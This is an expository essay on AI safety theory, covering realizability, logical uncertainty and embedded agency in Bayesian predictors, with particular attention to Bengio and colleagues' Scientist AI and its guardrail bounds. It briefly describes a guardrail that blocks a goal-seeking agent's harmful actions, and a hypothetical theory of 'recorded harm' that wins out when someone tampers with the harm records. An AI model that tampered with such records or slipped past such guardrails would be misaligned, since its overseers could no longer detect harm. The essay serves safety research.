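# Non-realizability and logical uncertainty in a predictive world model smaller than its world

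## Bayesian prediction by a system that is part of its world

Bayesian prediction considers several theories at once, weights each by how well it accounts for the evidence, and states its forecasts as probabilities. In AI safety, it is the basis of a proposal to build systems that only answer questions, instead of agents that pursue goals. The standard mathematics assumes that one of the reasoner's theories is true and that the reasoner has unlimited time to compute. An actual predictor is a computer in a building. It gets its data from instruments and text, and it is far smaller than the world people will ask it about. Researchers disagree about how much of the mathematics applies to such a machine, and about whether it helps that the machine never acts.

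### Weighing theories

A theory, or hypothesis, here means a rule that assigns a probability to every possible body of data. The hypothesis class is the set of theories under consideration. Each theory has a prior, which is its weight before any data arrive, and simpler theories usually get larger priors. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gave to the data that were observed. The posterior is the set of new weights obtained by multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one.

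Suppose a device prints a 0 or a 1 every minute and has so far printed 1, 1, 1. The class contains two theories. Under the "fair" theory, each digit is a 1 with probability 0.5, whatever came before, and under the "biased" theory the probability is 0.9. The fair theory is simpler and has a prior of 0.8.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of 1, 1, 1 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
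| Fair | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1000 | 0.41 |
| Biased | 0.2 | 0.729 | 0.1458 | 0.59 |

After three digits, the four-to-one preference for the fair theory has become roughly a three-to-two preference for the biased one. To predict the next digit, a Bayesian averages the two theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.74. This average is called the posterior predictive. Before any data, the average was 0.58.

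A system that adopted the leading theory would have answered 0.9. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat the difference between that answer and the average as a safety matter. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, a system that settles on one may report no danger, whereas averaging over both will give a substantial probability of harm.

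Whether we can trust such averages depends partly on realizability, the assumption that the hypothesis class includes the distribution that really generates the data and gives it a prior above zero. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If it holds and the class is countable, then with probability one the predictor's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives this guarantee from a classical theorem of probability. Suppose, however, that the device really prints a 1 seven times in ten. Then neither theory is true, so the case is non-realizable, or misspecified in statisticians' terms, and the guarantee no longer applies. There is still a limit on how much worse the average can do than any theory in the class. Less obviously, realizability also assumes that the reasoner can entertain, before the first observation,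 at least one theory that gets the probabilities of all the data exactly right.

Exact inference is the separate assumption that the reasoner carries out the multiplication and the sum for every theory without error. A pocket calculator is enough for two theories and three digits. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to illustrate why the
 task is hard in general. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state. Calculating the probability of rain given wet grass requires adding up all the other ways the grass could have become wet, such as sleet or a sprinkler, in combination with every other unspecified condition. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Exact inference therefore assumes a reasoner with unlimited computation and logical omniscience, the philosophical term for knowing every consequence of every theory it considers.

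Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A reasoner may have the true theory among its hypotheses but be unable to work out what that theory implies, or it may compute without error from hypotheses that are all false.

### The ideal that no computer can run

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious hypothesis class, which contains every theory that a computer could express. The probability of a string of data x is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when its program is made of coin flips. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Short programs get much more weight than long ones, so a 10-bit program has 1,024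 times the weight of a 20-bit program. The probability that a given digit comes next is the probability of the string with that digit added, divided by the probability of the string seen so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the breadth of the class by arguing that it covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, since the Church–Turing thesis holds that any precisely described procedure can be turned into a program.

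Solomonoff's predictor cannot be run as a program. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If some program did learn to predict every computable sequence, a second program could run it at each step and print a digit to which it gave a probability of no more than one half. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the first program would never learn to predict it. So no computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities with increasing accuracy, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different approximations do not always converge with one another, and that the probabilities being approximated depend on the choice of universal computer. The scheme is best taken as a standard of comparison. It also suggests a problem for a predictor inside its world, since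 here a reasoner has to be more powerful than everything it predicts in order to predict all of it.

### The Scientist AI

These ideas matter in practice for Scientist AI, a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the observations, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Because the exact average is infeasible to compute, the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate it. The intended uses include helping scientists with their research and checking other AI systems' proposed actions for the risk of harm.

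The design rests on an analysis that divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues for LawZero, the organisation doing the work, describes the aim as high intelligence with few affordances and a marked lack of goals. The system has no goals that persist between queries. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and its training data separate facts from what people have said. For example, the data record as a fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, and the system has to infer whether he was right.

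The newest formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three distributions. P* is the true distribution, which nobody knows. P_n is the exact Bayesian posterior after n observations. Q is the trained network, whose task is to approximate P_n. The paper calls Q "honest" if the prior, the class of theories and the data determine its answers, and the consequences of giving those answers have no influence on them. An honest Q can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues grant that P_n may miss the truth because of misspecification, scarce data or a bad prior, and that limited computing power keeps Q from matching P_n. Their safety theorem measures danger by P_n rather than by P*, and they leave open whether P_n captures the hazards that matter. So even keeping goals out of the system completely would not guarantee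 that its warnings are accurate. They rely on realizability, which they state as a formal requirement, to link P_n to P*.

They also concede, in one sentence, that modelling difficulties arise when the predictor is part of the world, and they cite the work that gave those difficulties their usual names.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) survey of open problems, begins with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, so he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. Given a game, he knows what each sequence of buttons would produce. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

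Emmy, the example agent in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", lives inside the environment she is trying to understand and change. She is made of the same stuff as her environment, with no clear boundary between them. She is also smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Demski and Garrabrant describe Bayesian reasoning as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling them out as evidence comes in. They ask how an agent could reason if it cannot hold even one correct candidate.

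Demski and Garrabrant formally model Alexei as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines Solomonoff's prior with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can handle any computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it could never exist in the worlds it reasons about. They call such reasoners dualistic and divide the task of replacing them into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (how to build or become a more capable successor that one can trust) and subsystem alignment (how to avoid creating parts that work against the whole).

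Embedded world-models is the area that concerns prediction. Demski and Garrabrant list seven problems in it:

- realizability, or the grain of truth: the real world is not among the reasoner's hypotheses;
- logical uncertainty;
- high-level models, which describe tables and chairs rather than particles;
- multi-level models, which require moving between descriptions of one world at different grains;
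- ontological crises, in which a reasoner discovers that the terms of its model, or of its goals, do not fit the real world;
- naturalized induction;
- anthropic reasoning, which deals with the possibility that several copies of the reasoner exist.

Three of these are most relevant to a machine that only predicts. Non-realizability means that every theory in the class is false, but the posterior still spreads its weight over them. This is the same problem as with the device whose true frequency was 0.7, except that the theories now describe the whole world.

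Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, a program's source code determines its output, so finding the output takes no further observation of the world, but until someone does the computation, a reasoner has to guess. Similarly, a page of code can state all the rules of the board game Go, giving a player the complete and true theory of the game, yet nobody can compute perfect play. Logical uncertainty also affects how a Bayesian learns from data. Updating requires the probability that each theory gave to the data, so a reasoner that cannot work out what a theory implies does not know how much to raise or lower that theory's probability. In 2016, Garrabrant and others proposed logical induction as one method for assigning probabilities to logical claims. Bengio and colleagues use their own term, computational uncertainty, for error in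 the network's answers that more computing, rather than more data, would remove.

Naturalized induction is learning from observation by a reasoner that treats itself and its sensors as physical parts of the world. Alexei's data appear on his screen, but a physical theory of Emmy's world describes events such as light striking a surface and charge moving in a circuit, without labelling any of them as what Emmy sees. She needs some way to connect the theory to her observations. Demski and Garrabrant mention one possible structure, in which the reasoner keeps its introspective knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and connects them with a bridge hypothesis, a claim about which physical events are its data. They doubt whether this is the right structure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead adapts AIXI so that the reasoner predicts its own actions and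 future perceptions as parts of a single sequence.

### Where action comes in

None of these three definitions mentions action. Each concerns the relation between a reasoner's beliefs and the world, or between its beliefs and their logical consequences, and each would make sense for an Emmy who could only watch. By contrast, a standard puzzle in decision theory involves an agent choosing between five dollars and ten. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the five, it assigns probability zero to taking the ten. When it then tries to calculate what it would gain by taking the ten, the formula for conditional probability requires dividing zero by zero. A system with no choice to make does not have to evaluate options it will reject, at least in this form, but it may still have to predict the effects of its own answers, which are events in the world once somebody reads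 them.

The three definitions therefore still apply to a system that does not act, and the disagreement is over how seriously the problems affect a pure predictor. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that a language that can state any scientific model, in words, mathematics and code of unlimited length, will contain a true theory. Demski and Garrabrant hold that a reasoner inside the world cannot contain a complete model of the world, and that it needs a different account of good reasoning rather than a closer approximation to Alexei's. Others would drop the requirement that a theory be complete and let it make claims about only some features of the data.

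## The view that a rich enough language contains a true theory

Defenders of realizability in AI safety claim only that some theory in the hypothesis class is true. They let the class include everything that a very expressive language can state, and nobody has to know in advance which theory is true.

### What makes a theory correct

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues build the hypothesis class out of statements. A statement is a sentence, formula or piece of code that asserts something definite about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each statement has a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A theory is a causal model. For every variable, it specifies a finite set of other variables as direct causes and a rule for computing the variable from those causes and some random bits. Because there are infinitely many statements, a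 model cannot list its rules one by one, so the paper treats a model as a computer program that takes a variable and returns the rule for it.

P* is then a probability distribution over complete assignments of true and false to all these variables. It also covers which observations end up in the dataset, since what people choose to measure or write down depends on the world. The prior, P_0, is also a distribution over these assignments, and it must give every causal model a probability above zero. Conditioning P_0 on a dataset of n observations produces P_n. By contrast, Q is a function that takes a context and a statement and returns a number strictly between 0 and 1. It has no memory of earlier queries, and in practice its answers will never form one perfectly consistent distribution.

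A causal model W is correct if P_0(· | W) = P*(·). Someone who started from the prior and then learned that W was true would give every statement its true probability. Requirement 3.11 is that the class contains at least one correct model. Since every model has a positive prior, this amounts to full realizability.

Under this definition, a correct model only has to give the right odds for a coin toss, because P* is a distribution. The model's random bits can determine the outcome. More than one model can be correct. For example, an object's mass in kilograms might determine its mass in pounds in one program, while the pounds determine the kilograms in another. If the two programs imply exactly the same probabilities, no evidence could distinguish them and there is no need to choose.

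To be correct, however, a model must be right about every statement, including claims about people's intentions, next year's prices and the effects of the predictor's own published answers. A model that got all of chemistry right but was slightly wrong about the price of wheat would not be correct.

### Why expect a correct theory to exist

Bengio and colleagues defend Requirement 3.11 in a short remark. They argue that, given the Church–Turing thesis, their unrestricted language of words, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model, and that the prior gives exponentially more weight to shorter descriptions.

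Any limit on length would exclude some theories merely for being long. Without one, the class contains countless theories that fit the existing data perfectly and then predict nonsense, but the prior limits their influence by giving longer theories less weight. A theory that uses 30 extra bits for special exceptions starts with about a billionth of the weight of the same theory without them, so it overtakes the simpler theory only if it gave the data a probability more than a billion times higher.

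Another argument, made by Bengio and colleagues in their 2025 paper, concerns size. The equations of physics take very few bits to state, and in principle a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could identify them. Working out what they imply for a collection of interacting molecules takes a lot of computation. If the same is true of the world in general, a predictor much smaller than the world could still represent a true theory of it, just as a page of equations can describe how a galaxy moves. The true theory's prior would also be small but not negligible, which matters for the bounds below.

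In the 2026 paper, every variable about the future must also share its causal rule with some variable about the past. Bengio and colleagues present this as the assumption that causal laws do not change. If it holds, existing data can inform the predictor's estimates of future events.

A language that can express every known scientific model may still be unable to express a correct one. Known models are approximations, and nobody claims that any of them gives the true probability of every statement. Requirement 3.11 holds only if some program of the permitted kind generates P* itself. The Church–Turing thesis leaves open whether the world's probabilities come from a procedure that a computer could carry out. The claim that they do is a further hypothesis about physics, which the remark does not establish. It may well be true, and it is hard to see what evidence would refute it.

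The proposal acknowledges some of the remaining gaps. The 2025 paper describes the choice of language as an important question and leaves open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about which theories to consider. The 2026 paper adds that the framework is expected to need a formalism that handles logical constraints and abstraction better than its causal models do. Requirement 3.11 is best read as a reasonable but unproven assumption that the rest of the framework depends on.

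### What realizability buys

If the language contains a true theory, a Bayesian predictor can make only a limited amount of error over its lifetime. Solomonoff proved the classic result, which is for binary data. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true probability. If the true theory has prior weight w, the expected sum of these errors over all time is at most ½ ln(1/w).

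The proof starts from the fact that the predictor's probability for any string of data is a weighted average of the theories' probabilities, so it is at least w times the true theory's probability for that string. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, so the predictor's total log loss exceeds the true theory's by at most ln(1/w), however long the string is. The expected extra loss at each step is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's, so these divergences add up to at most ln(1/w). By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between two probabilities for a binary event is at most half the KL divergence, which gives the factor of one half.

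If the biased theory, with its prior of 0.2, is true of the device that prints a 0 or a 1 every minute, the total expected squared error is at most ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. The first prediction is 0.58 when the true probability is 0.9, which contributes about 0.10 to this total.

In a more ambitious case, the true theory takes 100 bits to state, so w = 2^−100 and the bound is about 34.7 over all time. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,470, even if the predictor runs forever. Because the prior enters through a logarithm, a theory ten times as long makes the bound only ten times as large. A poor choice of language does little harm for the same reason. If translating the true theory into the predictor's language adds 200 bits to its length, the bound rises from 34.7 to about 104. The view is attractive in large part because the designers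 do not have to guess the truth or choose the perfect language, as long as the truth is in the class at some finite length.

The bound is less reassuring as a safety guarantee, because it limits the total squared error but not when the errors happen. A forecast that is off by 0.9 adds only 0.81 to the total, and it could be the one that matters most for safety. The bound also covers only predictions of the next item of data, and the data may never show whether a given action is harmful.

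### A bound on harm at every step

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a guarantee that would hold at every moment. They assume a countable set of theories, one of which is true and has a positive prior. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They aim to find an upper limit on the true theory's probability of harm without knowing which theory is true.

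In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If no two theories are the same distribution, the true theory's posterior then tends to one, with probability one. After enough data, a safe limit is the harm estimate of the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next, and without independence the true theory may never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories that disagree only about the first digit of a sequence. A first digit of 1 has probability δ, say 0.01, under the true theory and is certain under its rival. Under both theories, every later digit is a fair coin toss. In one run out of a hundred the first digit is a 1, and the true theory's posterior probability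 then falls to about a hundredth of its prior, if that prior was small. It stays there permanently, because both theories assign the same probabilities to all later digits.

What they can show is that the true theory is unlikely to do much worse than this. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior at any time. The proof follows the inverse of the posterior. Let v be the true theory's current weight, let P*(z) be the probability it gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) be the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by their current posteriors. After z, Bayes' rule makes the true theory's weight v P*(z) / m(z). The expected value of the inverse, when the true theory generates the data, is therefore

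Σ P*(z) × m(z) / (v P*(z)) ≤ (1/v) Σ m(z) = 1/v.

P*(z) cancels, and the values of m(z) add up to one. The inequality arises because the first sum leaves out any observation that is impossible under the true theory. So the inverse may go up or down at any step, but its expected next value is never higher than its present one. This makes it a supermartingale.

We can check this with the device. If the biased theory is true and has a weight of 0.2, the inverse of its weight is 5. A 1 arrives with probability 0.9 and lowers the inverse to 3.22, while a 0 arrives with probability 0.1 and raises it to 21. The average after one observation is 0.9 × 3.22 + 0.1 × 21 ≈ 5, the same as before.

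The last step uses Ville's inequality. A nonnegative supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If holding a share never makes money on average, the chance that its price ever rises a hundredfold is at most one in a hundred. Otherwise, buying the share and waiting for the rise would make money on average. Setting k to 1/δ gives the result for the posterior.

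Suppose the true theory takes 20 bits to state, so its prior is 2^−20, or about one in a million, and let δ be 0.01. Then, with probability at least 99%, its posterior never falls below about one in 105 million.

This guarantee is real, but the floor is so low that the guardrail cannot rely on the average over theories. If the true theory's weight is at its floor and the theory assigns probability 1 to an action causing catastrophe, it adds about a hundred-millionth to the average probability of harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unidentified member is right. A vote could go against that member, so to be sure of not underestimating the danger, the committee has to act on the highest estimate from any credible member.

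The guardrail ranks theories by posterior and counts a theory as credible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If the cut-off α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the credible set at every step, and the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's. In the example, α has to be below 9.5 × 10^−9. The set is always finite, but if the leading theory has half of the posterior, a cut-off just under 9.5 × 10^−9 could let in as many as 73 million theories. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

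They also give a case where such caution would be useful. One theory describes harm that occurs, and another describes harm that gets recorded. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights. If somebody tampers with the records, the theory of recorded harm will fit the data better, but it is the wrong one for safety. With a small enough α, the set will very probably contain both theories until the first failure, and a system that consults the theory of actual harm can treat tampering as something to avoid.

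All of this depends on the true theory's prior, which a designer has to estimate to choose α, even though nobody has identified that theory. If every theory in the class is false, the true prior is zero and no positive α is small enough. A later section discusses how a posterior behaves in that case. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to manage without a single model that is right about everything.

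### The exploding bandit

The 2024 paper includes an experiment on how much this caution reduces performance. The agent faced a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly chose among options, called arms, whose rewards it had to learn. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten features, each present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and random noise with variance one was added to each reward. The agent initially gave equal probability to all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updated by Bayes' rule after each reward. It favoured arms with higher expected rewards but chose with some randomness.

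If a reward went above a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The experimenters set the threshold near the expected average reward of the best arm, so that an agent pursuing its goal would tend to cause an explosion. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit, C. The episode also ended if the guardrail blocked every arm. Otherwise, an episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the main comparison used 10,000 episodes.

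Bengio and colleagues compared the cautious guardrail with one that used the ordinary posterior average, one based on the theorem for independent data, and a "cheating" one that used the true theory. Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died often when C was 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 93% chance of dying. When C was small enough, the agent almost never died with the cheating guardrail and never died with the posterior average. At larger values, the agent with the posterior average died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

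The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near one, it rarely blocked anything, and deaths were frequent. With α near zero, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed roughly like the posterior average, sometimes with both lower reward and more deaths. The guardrail from the theorem for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as conservative as the cautious one with a low α.

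The prior explains much of this. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00001. All the theories start with equal weight, and a guardrail with such a low cut-off has to take all of them into account, including the theory in which every feature of an arm counts, so it forbids nearly everything. For α above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate run of 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random, nothing was blocked and nothing exploded. When α was large, the cautious estimate was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem required, but those successes came mostly from the safer arms. For arms with a true explosion risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

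The guarantee holds when its assumption does, but the agent in this experiment gave up a lot to get it. The experiment was as favourable to realizability as possible, because the true hidden list was always among the 1,024 candidates and the problem was small enough for the agent to update on all of them. It measures how much the agent loses by being cautious when realizability holds, but gives no evidence about whether realizability would hold for a predictor of the real world.

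### Safe according to which distribution?

The 2024 bound concerns harm under the true theory. The 2026 safety theorem instead bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, and the difference shows how much still depends on realizability. Bengio and colleagues call a trained predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with releasing no answers. The probabilities in that comparison come from P_n. The chance of producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share.

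The proof does not use Requirement 3.11. The theorem would still hold if every causal model in the class were false, but it would then be about danger as estimated from a mistaken posterior. Suppose a chemical process is hazardous through a mechanism that none of the heavily weighted theories contains. P_n would give a low probability of harm, and a network that matched P_n perfectly would count as safe while approving the process. The paper accepts this limitation. It also has to assume separately that a long series of answers from P_n itself would stay within the limit on harm, because many releases that are acceptable one at a time might add up to an unacceptable risk.

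### Chemistry, quantum physics and correctness

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that limited computation will lead a trained system to favor approximate theories, which complicates the proposal. At scale, the system has to estimate each theory's likelihood with the same neural network that answers questions. Detailed theories tend to concentrate their probability on a few configurations of the data. If the network cannot identify those configurations, it will underestimate the theory's likelihood, and the theory will lose weight for predictions it never made.

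Their example is quantum physics. Its equations can be used to simulate small systems, but the calculations become infeasible for large molecules. Chemical theories use approximations that are less general and less accurate but require much less computation, so the approximate posterior will give them more weight in that domain. At still larger scales, biological concepts will replace chemical ones. Which theory gets the most weight will depend on the context, and an approximate theory may be valid only within its own domain.

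Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose that quantum physics really gives each of 20 observations a probability of 0.9, and chemistry gives each 0.8. With equal priors, an exact Bayesian would favour quantum physics by about 10 to 1. If the network can only recover a probability of 0.5 for each observation from the quantum equations, it will favour chemistry by about 12,000 to 1, and further observations of the same kind will increase those odds.

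On a strict reading, the winning theory is not correct in the sense of Requirement 3.11. A correct model gives every statement its true probability, whereas a chemical approximation is slightly off in its own domain and gives no probabilities for much of what lies outside it. Bengio and colleagues reply, in a footnote to their defence of the requirement, that theories with overlapping claims, such as physics and chemistry, can coexist in one causal model. That works where the theories agree, but a causal model has only one rule for each variable, so where the quantum and chemical predictions for a molecule differ, the rule can match at most one of them.

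On a more charitable reading, a correct model could contain chemistry in the form of true claims about how well chemistry works. For example, "This approximation gives the boiling point to within two degrees" is a statement about the world that can be exactly true even though the approximation is not. The system would still need some way of reasoning from a claim that gives only a range for the boiling point.

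Whichever reading we take, the preference for chemistry comes from the approximation, since P_n uses exact likelihoods and does not penalize theories that require more computation. The trained system could therefore give the true theory almost no weight even if Requirement 3.11 were satisfied, with that theory in the class and its exact posterior close to one. Solomonoff's bound and the floor of δ times the prior apply only to exact posteriors, so an estimated weight could fall much lower. The authors expect the estimates to improve with more computation, but that is a separate claim about how Q approaches P_n. Until the estimates improve, a cautious guardrail that ranks theories by estimated weight could leave the true theory out of the set it uses.

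## The view that a predictor inside the world cannot contain it

Critics of realizability argue from the premise that the predictor occupies a small part of the world and that other parts can compute too, perhaps with the same program. They make separate arguments about size, self-reference and equally powerful reasoners. None of these requires the predictor itself to act, although the argument about equally powerful reasoners usually requires someone else to act.

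### Size

A predictor's memory of m bits can be in at most 2^m states. If the rest of the world has k bits that can vary freely, the world has 2^k states for every state of the memory, so the predictor cannot have a separate internal state for each way the world could be. Demski and Garrabrant add that a model correct in every detail would have to include the predictor. The predictor's model of itself would then be as big as the predictor, leaving no room for anything else.

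The counting argument is correct, but it does not rule out an exact model in every world. A very regular world may have a short exact description, and a program can even contain a complete description of its own code. In the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of Demski and Garrabrant's chapter on prediction, one reader doubts that an embedded agent can never hold an exact model and asks what the claim assumes. The claim assumes that most of the world's detail has no shorter description, which is plausible for the molecules of a gas but false for a perfect crystal.

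In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the size argument. Their environment is a computation that can run any algorithm, and their agent is an automaton running inside a finite part of it. Because the automaton has finitely many internal states, it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs, however well it learns.

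For example, suppose a device repeatedly prints eight 0s and then a 1, and a predictor has three bits of memory, which it updates after each digit. Between one 1 and the next, the predictor must distinguish nine positions, but it has only eight states, so it must be in the same state at two of them. Because only 0s are arriving, it then repeats the states it went through between those two positions. When the next 1 is due, it is therefore in a state it was also in when a 0 was due, and it has to give the same probability both times. A fourth bit would solve the problem. Without it, no amount of data will help, even though the rule takes one line to state and the predictor uses all its memory for prediction.

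The rest of the paper is about agents whose goal is what Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity. An agent's interactivity is high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. Formally, interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour with no input, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it given the past behaviour. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

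Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks that saw only their own actions. Each network learned to choose actions that a continually updated predictor could anticipate but a frozen copy of that predictor could not. Deep linear networks learned and sustained this behaviour, and they did better with more layers. Networks with a standard nonlinearity failed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. The proposition about finite internal states applies to a system that only predicts, but these experimental results do not, because such a system chooses no behaviour and so has no interactivity to seek. Part of the finding about learning also holds by definition, since a predictor that stops updating makes the same errors as its frozen copy.

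### A short law that takes too long to run

Defenders of realizability can accept the size argument and reply that a theory needs to state only the world's laws, not list everything in the world. Bengio and colleagues relied on this when they pointed out that the equations of physics take few bits. A law needs a distribution over starting states before it can assign probabilities to data, but both may be short. Demski and Garrabrant grant the point, but write that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

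Conway's Game of Life, which Lewandowski and colleagues use as an example of their kind of environment, is a good test of the reply. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of live or dead cells that all change together by one fixed rule. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Imagine a world of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with opposite edges joined, that contains a predictor occupying a 100 by 100 block. The world has a million bits and the predictor has 10,000. Each cell outside the predictor starts live with probability one half.

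The predictor can easily store the true theory of this world, which fits in the last paragraph. It can also learn the rule from observation. A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, and these nine cells have only 512 possible arrangements. A few thousand observations of randomly filled neighbourhoods would probably cover them all.

Whether a particular cell will be live 100 steps from now depends on every cell within 100 places of it at the start. That is a square of 201 by 201, or 40,401 cells, about four times the predictor's memory. Even for a prediction 50 steps ahead, the square has 10,201 cells, which is still too many to fit.

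The predictor would also be too slow. Working out the cell at step 100 takes 1,333,300 cell updates. The world reaches that state in 100 steps because all its cells change at once. Even if each of the predictor's 10,000 cells could carry out one update per step, the calculation would take about 133 steps, so the predictor would finish after the event. A real predictor would be much slower, since, as Lewandowski and colleagues note, simulating one step of an automaton inside an environment may take several steps of the environment.

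Some laws have shortcuts. Suppose that in a long row of cells, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away from it was 1 at the start, so the predictor can ignore the 2,047 cells between them. Astronomers use an approximate shortcut when they forecast eclipses without following the Moon's atoms. In the Game of Life, no shortcut can answer every question. The game can run any program, so a general method for determining whether a pattern ever dies out could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved no method can do. Whether a pattern dies out within a fixed number of steps is always computable, but often no known method is much faster than running the pattern.

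For a question about step 100, the predictor can therefore keep the true theory and face logical uncertainty, because it doesn't know what probability that theory gives to the answer. It can instead use a theory that it can evaluate in time, such as "the cell will be as it is now with probability 0.8", but that theory is false, so its model is misspecified.

The predictor could use the true rule for the next few steps and rough theories for the distant future, much as people do. It would then be almost certain of the laws of its world and still depend on false theories for long-range forecasts. This is a reasonable way to run a small predictor, but it weakens the case for relying on realizability in safety work. Guardrails are often supposed to warn about slow or indirect consequences, where having the true laws in the hypothesis class helps least. The predictor in this example only observes,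 so taking away its ability to act would not remove the problem.

### A second copy that does the opposite

In Sterkenburg's argument, a second program runs a predictor and contradicts it. The program prints a 1 whenever the predictor gives a 1 a probability of one half or less, and a 0 otherwise. Somebody could write such a program for any predictor that a computer can run.

Against the earlier predictor, which gave a prior of 0.8 to the "fair" theory and 0.2 to the "biased" one, this device prints 0 forever. The predictor first forecasts a 1 with probability 0.58, so the device prints a 0. Both theories always give a 1 a probability of at least 0.5, so their average never falls to 0.5, and the predictor forecasts slightly more than a 50% chance of a 1 every minute.

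We could add the missing theory, "always 0", with a prior of 0.1, and reduce the others to 0.72 and 0.18. The forecast for the first digit is now 0.522, and the device prints a 0. This raises the new theory's weight and lowers the next forecast to 0.41, so the device prints a 1. The new theory gave this digit a probability of zero, so its weight falls to zero. From then on the device prints only 0s, and the predictor is no better off than before.

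This happens with every class, because the device changes along with the predictor. At each step, the printed digit has a true probability of 1 and the predictor gave it at most 0.5, so the squared error is at least 0.25. After n digits the total is at least n/4. If the device's sequence were one of the predictor's theories, with prior weight w, Solomonoff's bound would limit the total to ½ ln(1/w), so w could be at most e^(−n/2), or about 2 × 10^−22 for 100 digits. No positive weight stays below that limit for every n, so the sequence can't be one of the predictor's theories. An exact Bayesian predictor that a computer can run therefore leaves out at least one computable theory, and we can write that theory down.

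The construction requires some part of the world to calculate the predictor's probabilities in time and act on them. A second copy of the predictor with the same data can do this, even if the original is in a sealed room where nobody reads its answers, so the predictor does not have to act or even communicate. Demski and Garrabrant's illustration does involve communication. Somebody draws a map of a road that is still being built, and the builders look at the map and take a different route. Publishing a forecast makes the same effect easier to achieve, because people who read the forecast can react to it without a copy of the predictor.

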